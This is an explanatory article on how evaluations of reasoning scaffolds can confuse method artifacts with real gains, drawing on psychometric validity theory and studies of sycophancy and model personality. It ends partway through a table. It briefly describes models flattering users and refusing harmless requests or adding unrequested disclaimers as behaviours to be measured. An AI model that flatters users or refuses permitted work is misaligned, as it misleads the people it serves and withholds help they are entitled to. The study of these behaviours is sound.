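# Separating method artifacts from real capability gains in evaluations of reasoning scaffolds

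## What scaffold evaluations measure and where the score can go wrong

A reasoning scaffold is a set of instructions, a procedure or an agent structure that developers place around a language model to change how it works through a task without retraining it. Some scaffolds are one sentence long, such as a request to think step by step. Others make the model draft an answer, criticise it and rewrite it. The largest are programs that give the model tools and return the results to it.

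Developers use scaffolds to get more correct answers from a model and to improve its conduct, for example by making it more honest or less sycophantic (less prone to telling users what they want to hear). To find out whether a scaffold works, an evaluator gives the model the same test with and without it and compares the scores. The score can rise even if the model reasons no better, because properties such as honesty and sycophancy are constructs, which nobody can observe directly. The evaluator has to score something observable instead, and a scaffold can change that without changing the construct. A change in score that comes from how the evaluator measures the property, with no change in the property itself, is a method artifact.

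A hypothetical "stakeholder prompt" tells a model to do three things before it gives advice: list the stakeholders (everyone the decision affects), state its uncertainty, and check its draft for flattery. It also fixes the format of the reply, with a heading for each step and a one-line verdict at the end. Similar prompts exist. *SyPS* (Huang, Fu and Ren, 2026), for example, added to its test items an instruction to judge independently of the user's perspective. In a check on a subset of items, the rate of sycophantic replies fell by 19.6 percentage points where the model had to agree or disagree with a statement, and by 4.2 points where it had to say who was in the wrong in a personal dispute.

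### From test item to reported gain

*Inspect*, the UK AI Security Institute's open-source evaluation framework, divides a test into a dataset of items, "solvers" that produce the output, and a scorer. Its introductory example chains a step-by-step prompt, a generation step and a self-critique, and then has a model grade the result. In a scaffold evaluation, the scaffold turns each item into an output, a parser extracts the answer, a judge grades it, and the resulting score is compared with a baseline. The score can rise at any of these steps even if the reasoning has not improved.

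Every statement in the agree-or-disagree set that Huang and colleagues used rests on an unsupported assumption, so "agree" always counts as sycophantic. In the disputes, an online community had already ruled against every poster. A model that disagreed with everybody would therefore score perfectly on both sets, and some of the 19.6-point drop could reflect a general increase in disagreement. Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* similarly warns that developers who test only the cases where a model should search the web may end up with one that searches for almost everything. A fair test of the stakeholder prompt would include both users who are right and users who are wrong.

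A scaffold usually changes more than its author intends. It adds length, sets a tone, and may bring tools or extra attempts. Epoch AI's *why benchmarking is hard*, a newsletter post from a research group that runs benchmarks independently, reports that switching the scaffold alone moved scores on SWE-bench Verified, a test of software repair, by up to 11% for GPT-5 and up to 15% for Kimi K2 Thinking. The effect of extra attempts is the easiest to calculate. If each independent attempt had a hypothetical 30% chance of success, a model would succeed at least once on 66% of tasks with three attempts and on 83% with five. Counting a task as solved when any attempt succeeds would therefore more than double the score, even though no single attempt is any better.

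Scaffolds also make the output longer. Many evaluations score open-ended replies against a rubric, a written list of criteria, and a longer reply has more chances to meet them. *MoReBench* (2025), a test of moral reasoning with 1,000 dilemmas and at least 20 expert-written criteria for each, corrects for this by multiplying the average score by 1,000 and dividing by the average length in characters. A reply that doubles in length without meeting any new criterion therefore loses half its corrected score. The correction can also hide a real gain, because a scaffold that helps a model identify more issues will probably also make its replies longer.

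A parser is the code that extracts the final answer from the model's text. Suppose that without the stakeholder prompt, the model gives sound advice in a rambling paragraph, the parser finds no verdict, and the evaluator marks the item as failed. With the prompt, the model gives the same advice but ends with a verdict line, and the item passes. Scoring code also affected an evaluation at Anthropic, where Claude Opus 4.5 first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, partly because the grader rejected "96.12" when it expected "96.124991…". After staff fixed the grading and the tasks and switched to a less constrained scaffold, the model scored 95%. Because they made these changes together, we can't tell from the two scores how much of the 53-point gain came from the scaffold.

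When a parser can't score an output, evaluators often use a model judge, a second language model that scores it. For open-ended advice, Huang and colleagues told their judge to treat a reply as non-sycophantic if it gave a "balanced, independent, corrective, or qualified assessment". This definition is reasonable, but a scaffold that adds a statement of uncertainty to every reply supplies a qualification every time, whatever the advice. The judge agreed with human annotators on 86.4% of a sample of 500 replies, excluding unclear ones. The most common disagreements were over replies that expressed empathy without clear endorsement, and replies that partly validated the user and then added a qualification. The stakeholder prompt would produce many replies of the second kind, and evaluators can't tell from an overall agreement rate whether the judge's mistakes are spread evenly across replies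 with and without the scaffold.

The total score also depends on how much each kind of criterion counts. In *MoReBench*, 38.6% of the criteria concern identifying the relevant considerations, and 24.2% concern explaining how those considerations bear on one another. A prompt that makes a model list stakeholders is likely to help it meet the first kind, even if the model then does nothing with the list.

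The baseline can also distort the score if it differs from the scaffold in more than the feature being tested. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (Gupta, Jindal and colleagues, 2026) audited a sycophancy benchmark in which objections raised before the model answered had different effects from objections raised after, a difference originally attributed to timing. At the two weaker of four objection strengths, though, only the early objection named a particular answer. When the audit added the missing condition, naming an answer by itself raised the rate at which models followed the user by 14 to 50 points. With naming held equal, the timing effect reversed in three of five model set-ups. Scaffold comparisons can have the same fault, because a bare baseline lacks the scaffold's headings, length and format instruction as well as its flattery check. Scores also vary by chance. When Epoch AI varied prompt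 and temperature on GPQA-Diamond, a science test of 198 questions, one model's average scores ranged from 74% to 80%. The differences were not statistically significant, and repeated runs of a single set-up varied about as much.

### The gain as a sum

Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, gave psychologists a way to think about this: a test score reflects both the trait under study and the procedure that measures it. In its simplest additive form,

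S = C + M + E

where S is the observed score, C the part due to the construct, M the part due to the method (items, parser, judge, rubric) and E random error. Subtracting the baseline score from the scaffolded score gives the gain:

ΔS = ΔC + ΔM + ΔE

Any method effect that is the same in both conditions drops out of the comparison. A judge that scores every reply two points too high doesn't change the measured difference, but one that adds two points for headings inflates the scaffold's gain, because the scaffold produces the headings. Extra items and repeated runs shrink ΔE but not ΔM, so even a very large evaluation can give a precise but biased estimate.

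All the numbers in this table are invented, and random error is left out.

| Case | ΔC | ΔM | Observed gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model reasons better | +12 | 0 | +12 |
| The gain is mostly artifact | +2 | +10 | +12 |
| The model reasons worse and scores better | −3 | +15 | +12 |
| A length penalty hides a real improvement | +8 | −8 | 0 |

A reader who sees only the final column can't tell the first three cases apart. Education researchers faced this problem long before language models existed, when schools began preparing pupils for particular tests. In *Toward a Framework for Validating Gains Under High-Stakes Conditions*, Koretz, McCaffrey and Hamilton (2001) argued that the traditional ways of validating a test are inadequate for validating gains on it, and proposed a separate framework for distinguishing meaningful gains from inflated ones. Likewise, evidence that a judge scores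 ordinary replies accurately doesn't show that it accurately scores replies that a scaffold has reshaped.

The sum is only a way to keep track of its parts, which can interact. For example, near the top of the scale, even a large improvement in the construct can barely raise S.

### Four sources of a gain

The stakeholder prompt may raise a score through its content, its structure, its wording or its fit to the answer format. The content is the specific procedure. For example, the flattery check is meant to make the model check whether it would give the same advice to a user who wanted the opposite, and change the advice if it would not. The structure is working in ordered steps and writing something down before committing to an answer, which a list of quite different steps might achieve equally well. The wording is just the terms "stakeholder", "uncertainty" and "flattery", which the model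 copies into its reply and which the rubric may also contain. Fit to the format covers the verdict line that the parser can find and the headings under which a judge looks for each criterion.

*Scaffold, Not Vocabulary?* (İşcan, 2026) made similar distinctions for a coding scaffold that tells a model to try to refute its own programs, in the manner of the philosopher Karl Popper. The reported benefit could come from a judge that favors the vocabulary, from the steps that any scaffold imposes, or from the Popperian procedure. İşcan compared the full scaffold with a placebo scaffold (similar length and tone, no Popperian content) and a labels-only scaffold (the same headings without the procedure), and scored the programs with unit tests. Subtracting the labels-only result from the full result measures the combined effect of differences in procedure, density of instruction and length. It does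 not isolate the effect of the vocabulary, because both scaffolds have the same headings. The labels-only scaffold also keeps the output-format instructions, so any benefit from format would count there as a benefit of structure.

Gains from content and from structure may both be real improvements, because both can change how the model arrives at its advice. If writing down the people involved leads the model to notice that one of them cannot afford the plan, the advice is better, and it would be just as good if that step had a different heading. A purely structural gain weakens the case for the flattery check, since a plainer prompt would have produced the same gain, but it doesn't weaken the claim that the prompt helps.

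The effects of wording and format belong mostly to ΔM, but there are exceptions. The word "flattery" might itself make a model more wary, and a company whose software reads the verdict line benefits when that line is always present. Still, a repeated term or a tidy layout is not evidence that a model resists flattery.

Two invented replies show the difficulty. A user writes that he is about to put all his savings into his brother's restaurant, that he has run the numbers, and that he hopes to hear it is a good plan. The first reply follows the stakeholder prompt:

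> **Stakeholders:** you, your brother, the staff and the customers. **Uncertainty:** moderate, as with any investment. **Flattery check:** I have reviewed this answer and it is free of flattery. **Verdict:** You have run the numbers and you know your brother, so go ahead.

The second comes without headings:

I wouldn't put all of it in. If the place closes, you lose your cushion, and your brother owes you money he can't pay back. I can't tell from here whether your figures are right. I'd ask to see the lease and the monthly costs, and I'd keep at least six months' rent out of it whatever you decide.

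A rubric with one point each for naming stakeholders, stating uncertainty and checking for flattery could give the first reply three out of three. The second reply states a specific uncertainty and considers the brother, but it never mentions flattery, so it gets at most two. Yet the first reply repeats the user's own opinion, and none of its three headings affects the verdict. A careful judge might notice this, but İşcan's judge, which scored very consistently, still gave 10 of 20 points for substance to an output that contained only the Popperian labels.

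An outcome check, which scores what the output does or whether it is correct, would distinguish between the two replies. An evaluator could send the same facts again from a user who hopes to hear that the plan is bad, and record whether the verdict reverses.

### What a review of 445 benchmarks found

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) partly documents how well existing tests guard against such errors. The review began with 46,114 articles published between 2018 and 2024 at six leading conferences in machine learning and language processing. A keyword search for language model benchmarks (test sets with a fixed scoring rule) left 2,189 articles, and a language model screened those down to 522. Then 29 expert reviewers chose 445 and coded each with a common questionnaire on what the benchmark claims to measure, its tasks, its scoring and its claims. Two reviewers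 independently coded a random sample of 46 articles with moderate agreement (mean kappa 0.524, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance), so small differences between the review's percentages deserve little weight.

C enters the sum through the definition of the property being measured. Of the articles, 78.2% defined that property, but the reviewers judged 47.8% of those definitions to be contested. Alignment benchmarks often had this problem, and the reviewers gave "harmlessness" as an example. In 61.2% of articles, the property combined several abilities, which makes it harder to say what a higher total means.

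Most of the tasks differed somewhat from real use. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks, and 28.5% relied entirely on constructed ones. In 12.3% of the benchmarks, all the items came from readily available datasets, and in another 27.0%, some of them did.

Of the reviewed articles, 81.3% used exact matching at least in part, which makes scores depend on the answer's format and the parser, and 21.1% asked for structured output such as JSON. Model judges were used in 17.1%, but this figure is weak evidence of how common they are now, because the review covers articles only up to 2024 and leaves out benchmarks that companies release without going through a conference. Only 16.0% of the articles used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results, so in most of the others a reader cannot tell a gain from ΔE.

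Bean and colleagues recommend that evaluators test format skills separately, allow a model to retry when only the format was wrong, and check any automatic parser for bias. These steps would catch the rambling paragraph with no verdict line, but not the first reply about the restaurant, whose format is perfect. Of the articles, 53.4% offered any evidence that their benchmark measures what it claims to. Comparing benchmarks with one another can provide such evidence. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) compared 56 and found that some of those that shared a design correlated more strongly than those that shared a concept.

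## Convergent validity, discriminant validity and shared-method variance

Two scores can agree because they measure the same property or because evaluators obtained both in the same way. Psychologists faced this problem in the 1950s. Traits such as anxiety are as hard to observe as honesty in a language model, and psychologists measured many of them with questionnaires and ratings, so a quirk of the questionnaire could affect the scores for every trait. Their theory concerns differences between people, and a scaffold claim concerns a change within one model, but both depend on knowing what a score reflects.

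### Validating a test without a right answer

Some tests can be checked against an obvious standard, as when an employer compares aptitude test results with how well people later do the job. *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) deals with tests that have no such standard. A test of compulsive rigidity, for example, could be compared with a psychiatrist's opinion, but that opinion may be no better a measure than the test, because the psychiatrist also sees only a sample of behaviour. In the paper's example, the psychiatrist's rating depends partly on the patient leaning over to straighten a desk blotter.

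Cronbach and Meehl treated the construct as part of a theory. A nomological network is the set of laws, strict or statistical, that connect a construct with other constructs and with things people can observe. The network gives the construct its meaning and yields predictions. In their example, a test correlates 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when told they have failed an exam. The test might measure anxiety, but it might also measure academic ambition. They then imagine that the test also correlates 0.45 with fraternity brothers' ratings of tenseness, 0.68 with an existing anxiety scale, and negligibly with social class and vocational aim. The negligible correlations matter as much as the high ones because they make ambition an unlikely explanation.

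One of their cases, coaching, closely resembles a scaffold. A test that responds to coaching is a valid measure of thinking if the coaching improves how a pupil thinks in school, but a poor one if the coaching improves only the pupil's test-taking. They also argue that if people's scores change a great deal when the tester asks them to impress an employer instead of telling the truth, the scores can't be a very good guide to how those people usually behave. A prompt that raises a model's honesty score by a wide margin may therefore have made the model more honest, or the score may simply be easy to move.

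Cronbach and Meehl doubted that a single number could usually express a test's validity, and suggested looking for bounds instead. In their example, a test is supposed to measure creativity, which is defined as independent of knowledge. If the test correlates 0.40 with a test of arithmetic knowledge, at least 16% (0.40 squared) of its reliable variance has nothing to do with creativity. If it correlates 0.60 with performance on a laboratory puzzle that calls for some creativity, at least 36% is relevant. They called the second figure tentative because the test and the puzzle might overlap in something other than creativity, and a shared method would be one such overlap.

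### The multitrait-multimethod matrix

Campbell and Fiske argued that a study with only one trait (their word for a construct) and one measurement method cannot separate the two. Their design measures at least two traits, each by at least two methods, and correlates every score with every other. The resulting table, the multitrait-multimethod matrix, contains four kinds of correlation.

| What the two scores share | Campbell and Fiske's name | What can produce the correlation |
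|---|---|---|
| Trait and method | Reliability | The trait and the method |
| Trait only | Validity | The trait, and any overlap between the methods |
| Method only | Heterotrait-monomethod | A real relation between the traits, and the method |
| Neither | Heterotrait-heteromethod | A real relation between the traits, and any overlap between the methods |

The multitrait-multimethod matrix groups scores by method, which divides the table into blocks. A monomethod block holds the correlations among scores from a single method. Its diagonal holds the reliabilities, and the triangle beside it holds the correlations between different traits. A heteromethod block compares two methods. Its diagonal holds the validities, which are the correlations between scores for the same trait, and the triangles on either side hold the correlations between scores that share neither trait nor method.

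Convergent validity requires the validities, which are the correlations between different methods of measuring the same trait, to be clearly above zero and large enough to justify further study. Discriminant validity requires three more comparisons. Each validity should exceed the correlations in its row and column between scores that share neither trait nor method. It should also exceed the correlations between different traits measured by the same method. For example, two methods of measuring honesty should agree more closely than one judge's scores for honesty and tact. Finally, the traits should correlate in the same pattern whichever method is used.

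The published data that Campbell and Fiske collected rarely met these requirements. In one study of 166 people, peers' ratings of intelligence and effort correlated 0.66, although objective measures of the two correlated only 0.10. Much of the difference looks like a halo effect, in which one overall impression influences separate ratings. Peers' ratings of intelligence also correlated 0.46 with the objective measure of effort, which undermines the seemingly respectable validities of 0.46 for intelligence and 0.40 for effort. In a study of schoolchildren, peer ratings of courtesy and honesty correlated 0.74, but peer ratings of honesty correlated only 0.12 with a word-association test of honesty.

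Method effects can occur even when no rater's judgment is involved. When a researcher used an activity wheel to measure drives in rats, the measures of hunger and thirst correlated 0.87, about as highly as each correlated with itself on a retest. An automatic scorer can likewise make different properties look alike.

Whether something counts as trait or method depends on the purpose of the test. A general tendency to disagree distorts the agree-or-disagree sycophancy items that Huang and colleagues used, but a researcher studying assertiveness might want to measure that tendency. If two measures of one trait don't agree, one or both may be faulty, or the trait may not be a single thing. For example, a model could be sycophantic about people's conduct but not about facts, and "sycophancy" would then need to be split into separate traits.

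In *The Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, Trochim gives three reasons why researchers have seldom used the full design. First, they have to measure every trait by every method, which is often impractical with people. Second, the matrix yields no single coefficient to test. Third, reading the matrix takes judgement, much like a physician's reading of an x-ray, so different researchers can legitimately reach different conclusions. The first requirement is much easier to meet with language models, which can take another test with little extra effort.

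### How a shared method raises a correlation

Adding weights to the earlier sum of construct, method and error shows how large the effect can be. Put scores, traits and method effects on a standard scale, with mean 0 and variance 1, and write a score as

X = λT + μM + E

where T is the trait, and the loadings λ and μ give the weight of trait and method in the score. Assume that trait, method and error are unrelated to one another. The variance of the score is then λ² + μ² plus the error variance, and these add up to 1.

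Now take two traits, A and B, whose true correlation is ρ, and measure both by the same method:

X₁ = λ₁A + μ₁M + E₁

X₂ = λ₂B + μ₂M + E₂

The correlation between two standardised scores is the average of their product. When we multiply the two lines out, A times B averages ρ, M times M averages 1, and every other product averages zero. What remains is

r = λ₁λ₂ρ + μ₁μ₂

The first term is the real relation between the traits, shrunk because neither score measures its trait perfectly. The second is shared-method variance, which stays in the sum even when the traits are unrelated.

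Suppose, with invented numbers, that honesty and resistance to flattery have a true correlation of 0.2 across a set of models, and that an evaluator measures both with a model judge and again with outcome checks. Every loading is 0.6. Each score is then 36% trait, 36% method and 28% error. If the judge's method effect is independent of the outcome checks', the matrix contains these values:

| What the two scores share | Calculation | Correlation |
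|---|---|---|
| Trait and method | 0.36 + 0.36 | 0.72 |
| Trait only | 0.6 × 0.6 | 0.36 |
| Method only | 0.36 × 0.2 + 0.36 | 0.432 |
| Neither | 0.36 × 0.2 | 0.072 |

An evaluator with only the judge's scores would report a correlation of 0.432 between honesty and resistance to flattery, more than twice the true figure. With both methods, the evaluator finds some convergent validity, since the same trait correlates 0.36 across methods, well above both zero and the 0.072 between different traits across methods. Discriminant validity fails because different traits measured by the same method correlate even more highly, at 0.432. With equal loadings, the same-trait correlation is the higher of the two only if λ²(1 − ρ) exceeds μ², so the method loading μ would have to drop from 0.6 to below about 0.54.

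Half of the 0.72 reliability comes from the method, so it does not establish that the scores are valid. A judge can score consistently while rewarding the wrong thing, as İşcan's judge did with Popperian labels.

The same arithmetic gives a rough estimate of the method loading in the synthetic example that Campbell and Fiske used to explain their design. Two traits in that example correlate 0.51 when they share a method and 0.22 when they don't. If the methods are independent and the loadings equal, the difference of 0.29 is μ², so the method loading is about 0.54.

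A shared method can also hide a real correlation between traits. If a judge scores long replies higher on honesty but lower on tact, the two method loadings have opposite signs. In the worked case, the observed correlation would be 0.072 − 0.36 = −0.288, even though the traits themselves have a slight positive correlation.

### When the methods are themselves related

An evaluator who distrusts one model judge will often add another. The two judges may have learned from much of the same text, and both may prefer headings, hedges and length. Writing φ for the correlation between two method effects gives a formula that covers all four kinds of correlation:

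r = λ₁λ₂ρ + μ₁μ₂φ

Here ρ is 1 when both scores measure the same trait, and φ is 1 when both come from the same method. In the table, the loadings are fixed at 0.6 and the true trait correlation at 0.2, so the method-only correlation is 0.432 in every row.

| Correlation between the methods (φ) | Same trait, two methods | Different traits, two methods | Does the validity exceed 0.432? |
|---|---|---|---|
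| 0 | 0.36 | 0.072 | No |
| 0.5 | 0.54 | 0.252 | Yes |
| 0.8 | 0.648 | 0.36 | Yes |

The judges measure honesty equally badly in all three rows. But as their preferences converge, their agreement on honesty rises from 0.36 to 0.648, and the comparison no longer reveals the problem. With these loadings, the judges pass whenever the correlation between the methods is above 0.2.

In every row, the validity exceeds the correlation between scores that share neither trait nor method by the same 0.288. Campbell and Fiske noticed this property and concluded that in practice researchers can perhaps hope only for evidence of relative validity, meaning agreement about a trait beyond whatever the methods share. So a reader can learn little from "our two judges agree at 0.65" unless the evaluator also reports how well one judge's honesty scores agree with the other's scores for a different trait.

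In one study, the effects of ability and test method can't be fully separated. Researchers tested knowledge of mechanical and electrical facts with verbal and pictorial questions. A later analysis attributed 61% of the systematic variance to a general factor, about 21% to the form of the question and about 11% to the content. The general factor might be practical competence of the kind people gain in a workshop. But both forms used multiple choice and the same kind of answer sheet, and both favored people who were used to taking tests, so the general factor might equally be a method effect shared by both forms.

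Campbell and Fiske therefore advised researchers to choose methods that differ as much as possible in their data sources and scoring. By that standard, a judge and a unit test make a better pair than two judges. Campbell and Fiske also recommended including traits that theory expects to be unrelated. If ρ is zero, any correlation between scores that share neither trait nor method must come from overlap between the methods.

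### How large is shared-method variance?

Management researchers have argued for decades about bias from shared methods, since they often measure every variable in a study with one questionnaire. Reviews by Podsakoff and colleagues in 2003 and 2012 treated the bias as an important problem that researchers need to identify and control. Paul Spector has long disagreed. *Method Variance as an Artifact in Self-Reported Affect and Perceptions at Work*, which Spector published in 1987, brought together multitrait-multimethod analyses, studies of people's tendencies to agree with statements or to present themselves well, and comparisons of self-reported with recorded absence from work. The data gave little sign of serious bias. Spector limited this conclusion to properly developed instruments of the kind examined, and added that it didn't establish their validity.

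Nearly twenty years later, Spector (2006), in *Method Variance in Organizational Research Truth or Urban Legend?*, went further, doubting that a method by itself inflates correlations to any significant degree. Spector proposed dropping the term "common method variance" and looking instead for biases that arise from particular combinations of construct and method. Spector, Rosen and colleagues (2019) later developed a similar view, which they call measure-centric, in *A New Perspective on Method Variance*. *Common Method Variance in IS Research* compared several ways of assessing the problem in a survey of 227 people and found method variance but no substantial bias. Bozionelos and Simmering (2022), in *Methodological threat or myth?*, also regard the danger as exaggerated.

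The formula explains part of the disagreement. A shared method raises the observed correlation and random error lowers it, so the two can cancel out. With trait loadings of 0.6 and a true correlation of 0.2, method loadings of about 0.36 would leave the observed correlation at 0.2. Method loadings of 0.2 would give an observed correlation of 0.112, below the true value. A researcher can therefore find little inflation in a questionnaire that contains substantial method variance.

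The evidence on both sides comes from employees' answers to questionnaires about their work, so it doesn't settle how large the effect is for model judges. If bias depends on the combination of construct and method, as in Spector's alternative, a judge might score factual accuracy fairly but honesty badly, and its good record on accuracy would not be evidence about honesty. Campbell and Fiske's design can detect such a difference if the evaluator reads each trait's results separately instead of averaging them.

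### Statistical remedies

If an evaluator already has scores from a single method, a statistical correction is tempting. The simplest uses a marker variable, an idea that Lindell and Whitney proposed in 2001. The researcher measures, by the same method, something with no theoretical connection to the traits. Any correlation between the marker and the traits should then come from the method, and the researcher removes it:

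adjusted r = (r − m) / (1 − m)

where m is the marker's correlation with the traits. In the worked case, a marker with a method loading of 0.6 would correlate 0.36 with each trait score. The adjusted correlation is (0.432 − 0.36) / (1 − 0.36), or about 0.11. That is below the true 0.2 only because random error remains.

The correction requires a marker that is unrelated to the traits and exactly as exposed to the method as they are. Spelling, for example, could be a poor marker for a model judge that scores honesty. A judge has far less room for impression when it looks for misspelt words, so its spelling scores might have a method loading of only 0.2. The marker's correlation with honesty would then be 0.12, and the adjusted correlation about 0.35, still much too high. The scores alone don't show whether a marker is as exposed to the method as the traits are.

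A more ambitious remedy is to estimate the method effect as a latent factor, an unobserved variable inferred from the pattern of correlations. Schimmack's *Open Communication about the invalidity of the race IAT* shows how much the choice of method factor can change a validity estimate. The Implicit Association Test (IAT) infers attitudes from how quickly people sort words and pictures. An earlier model by other researchers assumed that one method factor affected all such tests, whichever of the studied attitudes they measured. It gave the race IAT and a brief version of it method loadings of 0.11 and 0.02. The product of the two is 0.0022, so the shared method explained almost none of their 0.52 correlation. Schimmack then gave the race tests their own method factor. The new model fitted the data better, and the estimated share of valid variance in the race IAT fell from 43% to 22%.

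Such estimates face an identification problem because different explanations can imply exactly the same correlations. In the worked case, traits that correlate 0.2 and independent methods produced validities of 0.36, correlations of 0.432 between scores that share only a method, and correlations of 0.072 between scores that share neither trait nor method. Apart from rounding, the whole matrix, including the reliabilities, would be the same if the traits were unrelated, the methods correlated 0.17, the trait loadings were 0.54 and the method loadings were 0.66. No amount of data can distinguish between these two accounts. Adding traits or methods doesn't help either if the loadings stay equal, because the matrix still contains only the same few distinct values.

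Real loadings differ, which gives a model more information to estimate from, but often not enough. *Throwing Out the Bathwater but Keeping the Baby* (Marsh, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard model, which gives every trait and every method its own factor and lets traits correlate with traits and methods with methods. This model frequently fails to reach a solution, or returns impossible ones such as negative variances, even on data simulated to suit it. Researchers therefore simplify it by assuming that the methods are uncorrelated, leaving out one method factor, or replacing the method factors with correlated error terms. Each simplification restricts the results the model can produce. Assuming uncorrelated methods would be especially bad when the methods are two model judges.

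Marsh and colleagues propose extending Campbell and Fiske's approach by measuring every combination of trait and method with several items, using a factor model to remove random error from the correlations, and then applying the original comparisons with standard errors and significance tests. This version doesn't try to split each score into trait and method. It also compares the average correlation among traits under each method, since a marked difference suggests that one method adds more shared variance than another.

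Marsh and colleagues demonstrated the technique on 18,047 eighth-grade students in four countries, with five constructs (such as self-concept, intrinsic motivation and achievement) in mathematics and four sciences. The same construct in two different subjects correlated 0.43 on average. That was 0.28 more than different constructs in different subjects, but only 0.04 more than different constructs in the same subject. Achievement scores in different subjects correlated between 0.68 and 0.82, so they hardly distinguished the subjects. School subjects stood in for methods, but Marsh and colleagues treat them as meaningful in their own right, so the figures illustrate the technique and don't estimate an artifact.

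Correcting for random error doesn't remove the method effect. When the same judge scores several items, its preferences affect all the scores, and the factor model counts those preferences as part of what the items measure. In the worked case, correcting for a reliability of 0.72 raises the method-only correlation from 0.432 to 0.6 and the validity from 0.36 to 0.5. Discriminant validity still fails, and the apparent correlation between the two traits is now even further above their true correlation of 0.2.

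The extended approach also needs at least two traits and two methods, preferably three or more items for each combination, and, by a conservative rule, more than 200 participants. An evaluator would struggle to find 200 substantially different language models. Collecting 200 replies from one model is easy, but correlations among them describe how that model's replies vary, not how models differ.

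### Three accounts of validity

The matrix shows whether scores behave as a theory of the construct predicts. Philosophers of measurement disagree about whether this is what makes a measure valid. In *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, Freiesleben (2026) compares three accounts of validity and defends the one that descends from Cronbach and Meehl. The three accounts would require different evidence that the stakeholder prompt makes a model more resistant to flattery.

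The nomological account defines a capability by its place in a network of relations. Freiesleben gives the example of reasoning, which a leading theory of human cognitive abilities links to working memory and other research distinguishes from emotional intelligence. A developer would lay out this network, build and check a benchmark for each narrow task in it, combine the results into capability scores, and test whether those scores correlate across models as expected from the network.

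Before testing the stakeholder prompt, the evaluator would write down which scores should change. The model's verdict should depend less on what the user hopes to hear, but the model should still agree with users who are right, and its arithmetic should stay about the same. If the judge's scores for arithmetic also rose, the evaluator might suspect a method effect, although the prompt might also have made the model more careful in general. The evaluator could distinguish these explanations by checking whether the model got more sums right.

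In Samuel Messick and Michael Kane's inferential account, evidence has to support each step from a score to its interpretation and use. For the prompt, those steps run from the judge's marks to resistance on the test items, then to other questions, and then to the customers who will use the product. An advantage of this account is that the evidence required depends on the claim. A company that only wants a verdict line its software can read needs evidence about format, not a theory of flattery. Freiesleben objects that the account does little to help define a complex construct, and notes that Kane himself turned to nomological networks for that.

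Denny Borsboom's causal account of validity is the strictest. It requires that the property exist and that differences in it cause the differences in scores. Schimmack, who also reads latent factors as real causes, gives the example of a study of 11,284 people in which self-reported weight correlated 0.98 with weight measured on a scale several weeks later. The correlation supports the self-reports because we know that what people say they weigh doesn't affect the scale's reading.

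Freiesleben considers the causal account too demanding for language models. It is unclear what it would mean for a model to possess reasoning rather than behave in ways that resemble it, and research on models' internal mechanisms has so far explained mainly narrow behaviours, such as addition. Borsboom objects to the nomological account because correlations, however large, are never enough. Freiesleben grants that correlations don't establish causes, but argues that real causes would produce systematic correlations, so a coherent pattern of correlations is at least necessary.

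That defence works better for a leaderboard than for a scaffold. Correlations across many models can show that a benchmark belongs with other tests of reasoning, but not why one model's score rose after someone changed its prompt. The causal account is useful here because the evaluator controls the prompt and can change one part at a time. If the score stays up after the evaluator removes the flattery check and keeps the headings, the check didn't cause the gain. The evaluator can learn this without deciding whether a model "possesses" resistance to flattery, but still needs a network to decide which effects of the prompt count as resistance and which are only tidier replies.

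All three accounts leave open what to blame when the results disappoint. Cronbach and Meehl pointed out that a failed prediction may mean that the test doesn't measure the construct, that the theory is wrong, or that the experiment was a bad one. Freiesleben thinks researchers should often suspect the benchmark first, because benchmark building is still immature. A developer who is fond of a scaffold could abuse that advice by blaming the benchmark for every poor result and keeping the good ones. As a safeguard, Cronbach and Meehl required anyone who rescores a test or revises the theory to try the new version on data that played no part in the revision.

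## What validity tests have found in language models

Researchers first applied these tests to language models using questionnaires that psychologists had written for people. In *Personality Traits in Large Language Models*, Serapio-García, Safdari and colleagues (2023) used the 300-item IPIP-NEO and the 44-item Big Five Inventory, which both measure extraversion, agreeableness, conscientiousness, neuroticism and openness. To get enough variation to correlate, they put every item into 1,250 prompts, which combined 50 short biographies ("I like to remodel homes") with five instructions and five ways of presenting the answer options. For each model, they then correlated scores on the two questionnaires across the prompts.

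A revised version of the paper covers 18 models. In the best of those trained to follow instructions, scores for the same trait on two questionnaires correlated 0.90 on average. In models without that training, the correlation was close to zero. Discriminant validity required same-trait correlations to exceed different-trait correlations by at least 0.40 on average. GPT-4o passed with a difference of 0.48, while GPT-3.5 Turbo failed with 0.28, even though its same-trait correlation was 0.84.

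The two questionnaires were barely different methods in Campbell and Fiske's sense. Both asked the model to rate statements about itself on a five-point scale, and the researchers read both sets of answers from the probabilities the model gave to the options. Both also used the same prompt variations, so a wording that raised ratings in one could have raised them in the other. The 11 additional tests, of related qualities such as aggression and creativity, were questionnaires too. The results show that some models answer consistently when given a persona, but they don't show that the models behave the way their answers describe.

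Li, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *AI Psychometrics*, also relied on questionnaire answers when they reported that four older models generally met the criteria for validity. Their procedure chose the first answer at random and then showed the model all its previous answers before each new question, so a model could look consistent just by continuing a pattern.

### What 25 models said and did

A mismatch between a model's personality scores and its behaviour might only mean that human traits describe models badly. To rule this out, *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (Contreras, 2026) introduced 300 items about things language models are known to do, such as refusing harmless requests or adding unrequested disclaimers. Each of 25 models from 17 developers answered every item 30 times, in a fresh conversation each time. The study collected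 258,097 responses, including answers to a standard human questionnaire used for comparison.

Factor analysis, which looks for groups of items whose scores rise and fall together, reduced 240 of the items to 100 that measured five traits. The traits were responsiveness (adapting to the user and engaging with the request), deference (staying within the request and withholding judgement), guardedness (caution and refusal), boldness (originality and confidence) and verbosity (habitually adding preambles, disclaimers and offers). The questionnaire was excellent by the usual internal standards. Each scale had a reliability of at least 0.93, and Contreras found the same five factors when analysing the two halves of the data separately.

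To measure behaviour, Contreras wrote 20 ordinary user requests that invited the traits without demanding them, and sampled five replies to each request from every model, 2,500 in all. A panel of 151 people gave 906 ratings to 300 of the replies. Three model judges (Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro) rated the full set on the same statements, except that no judge rated replies from its own developer's models. The table gives the correlations across the 25 models.

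| Trait | Self-report and people | Self-report and model judges | People and model judges |
|---|---|---|---|
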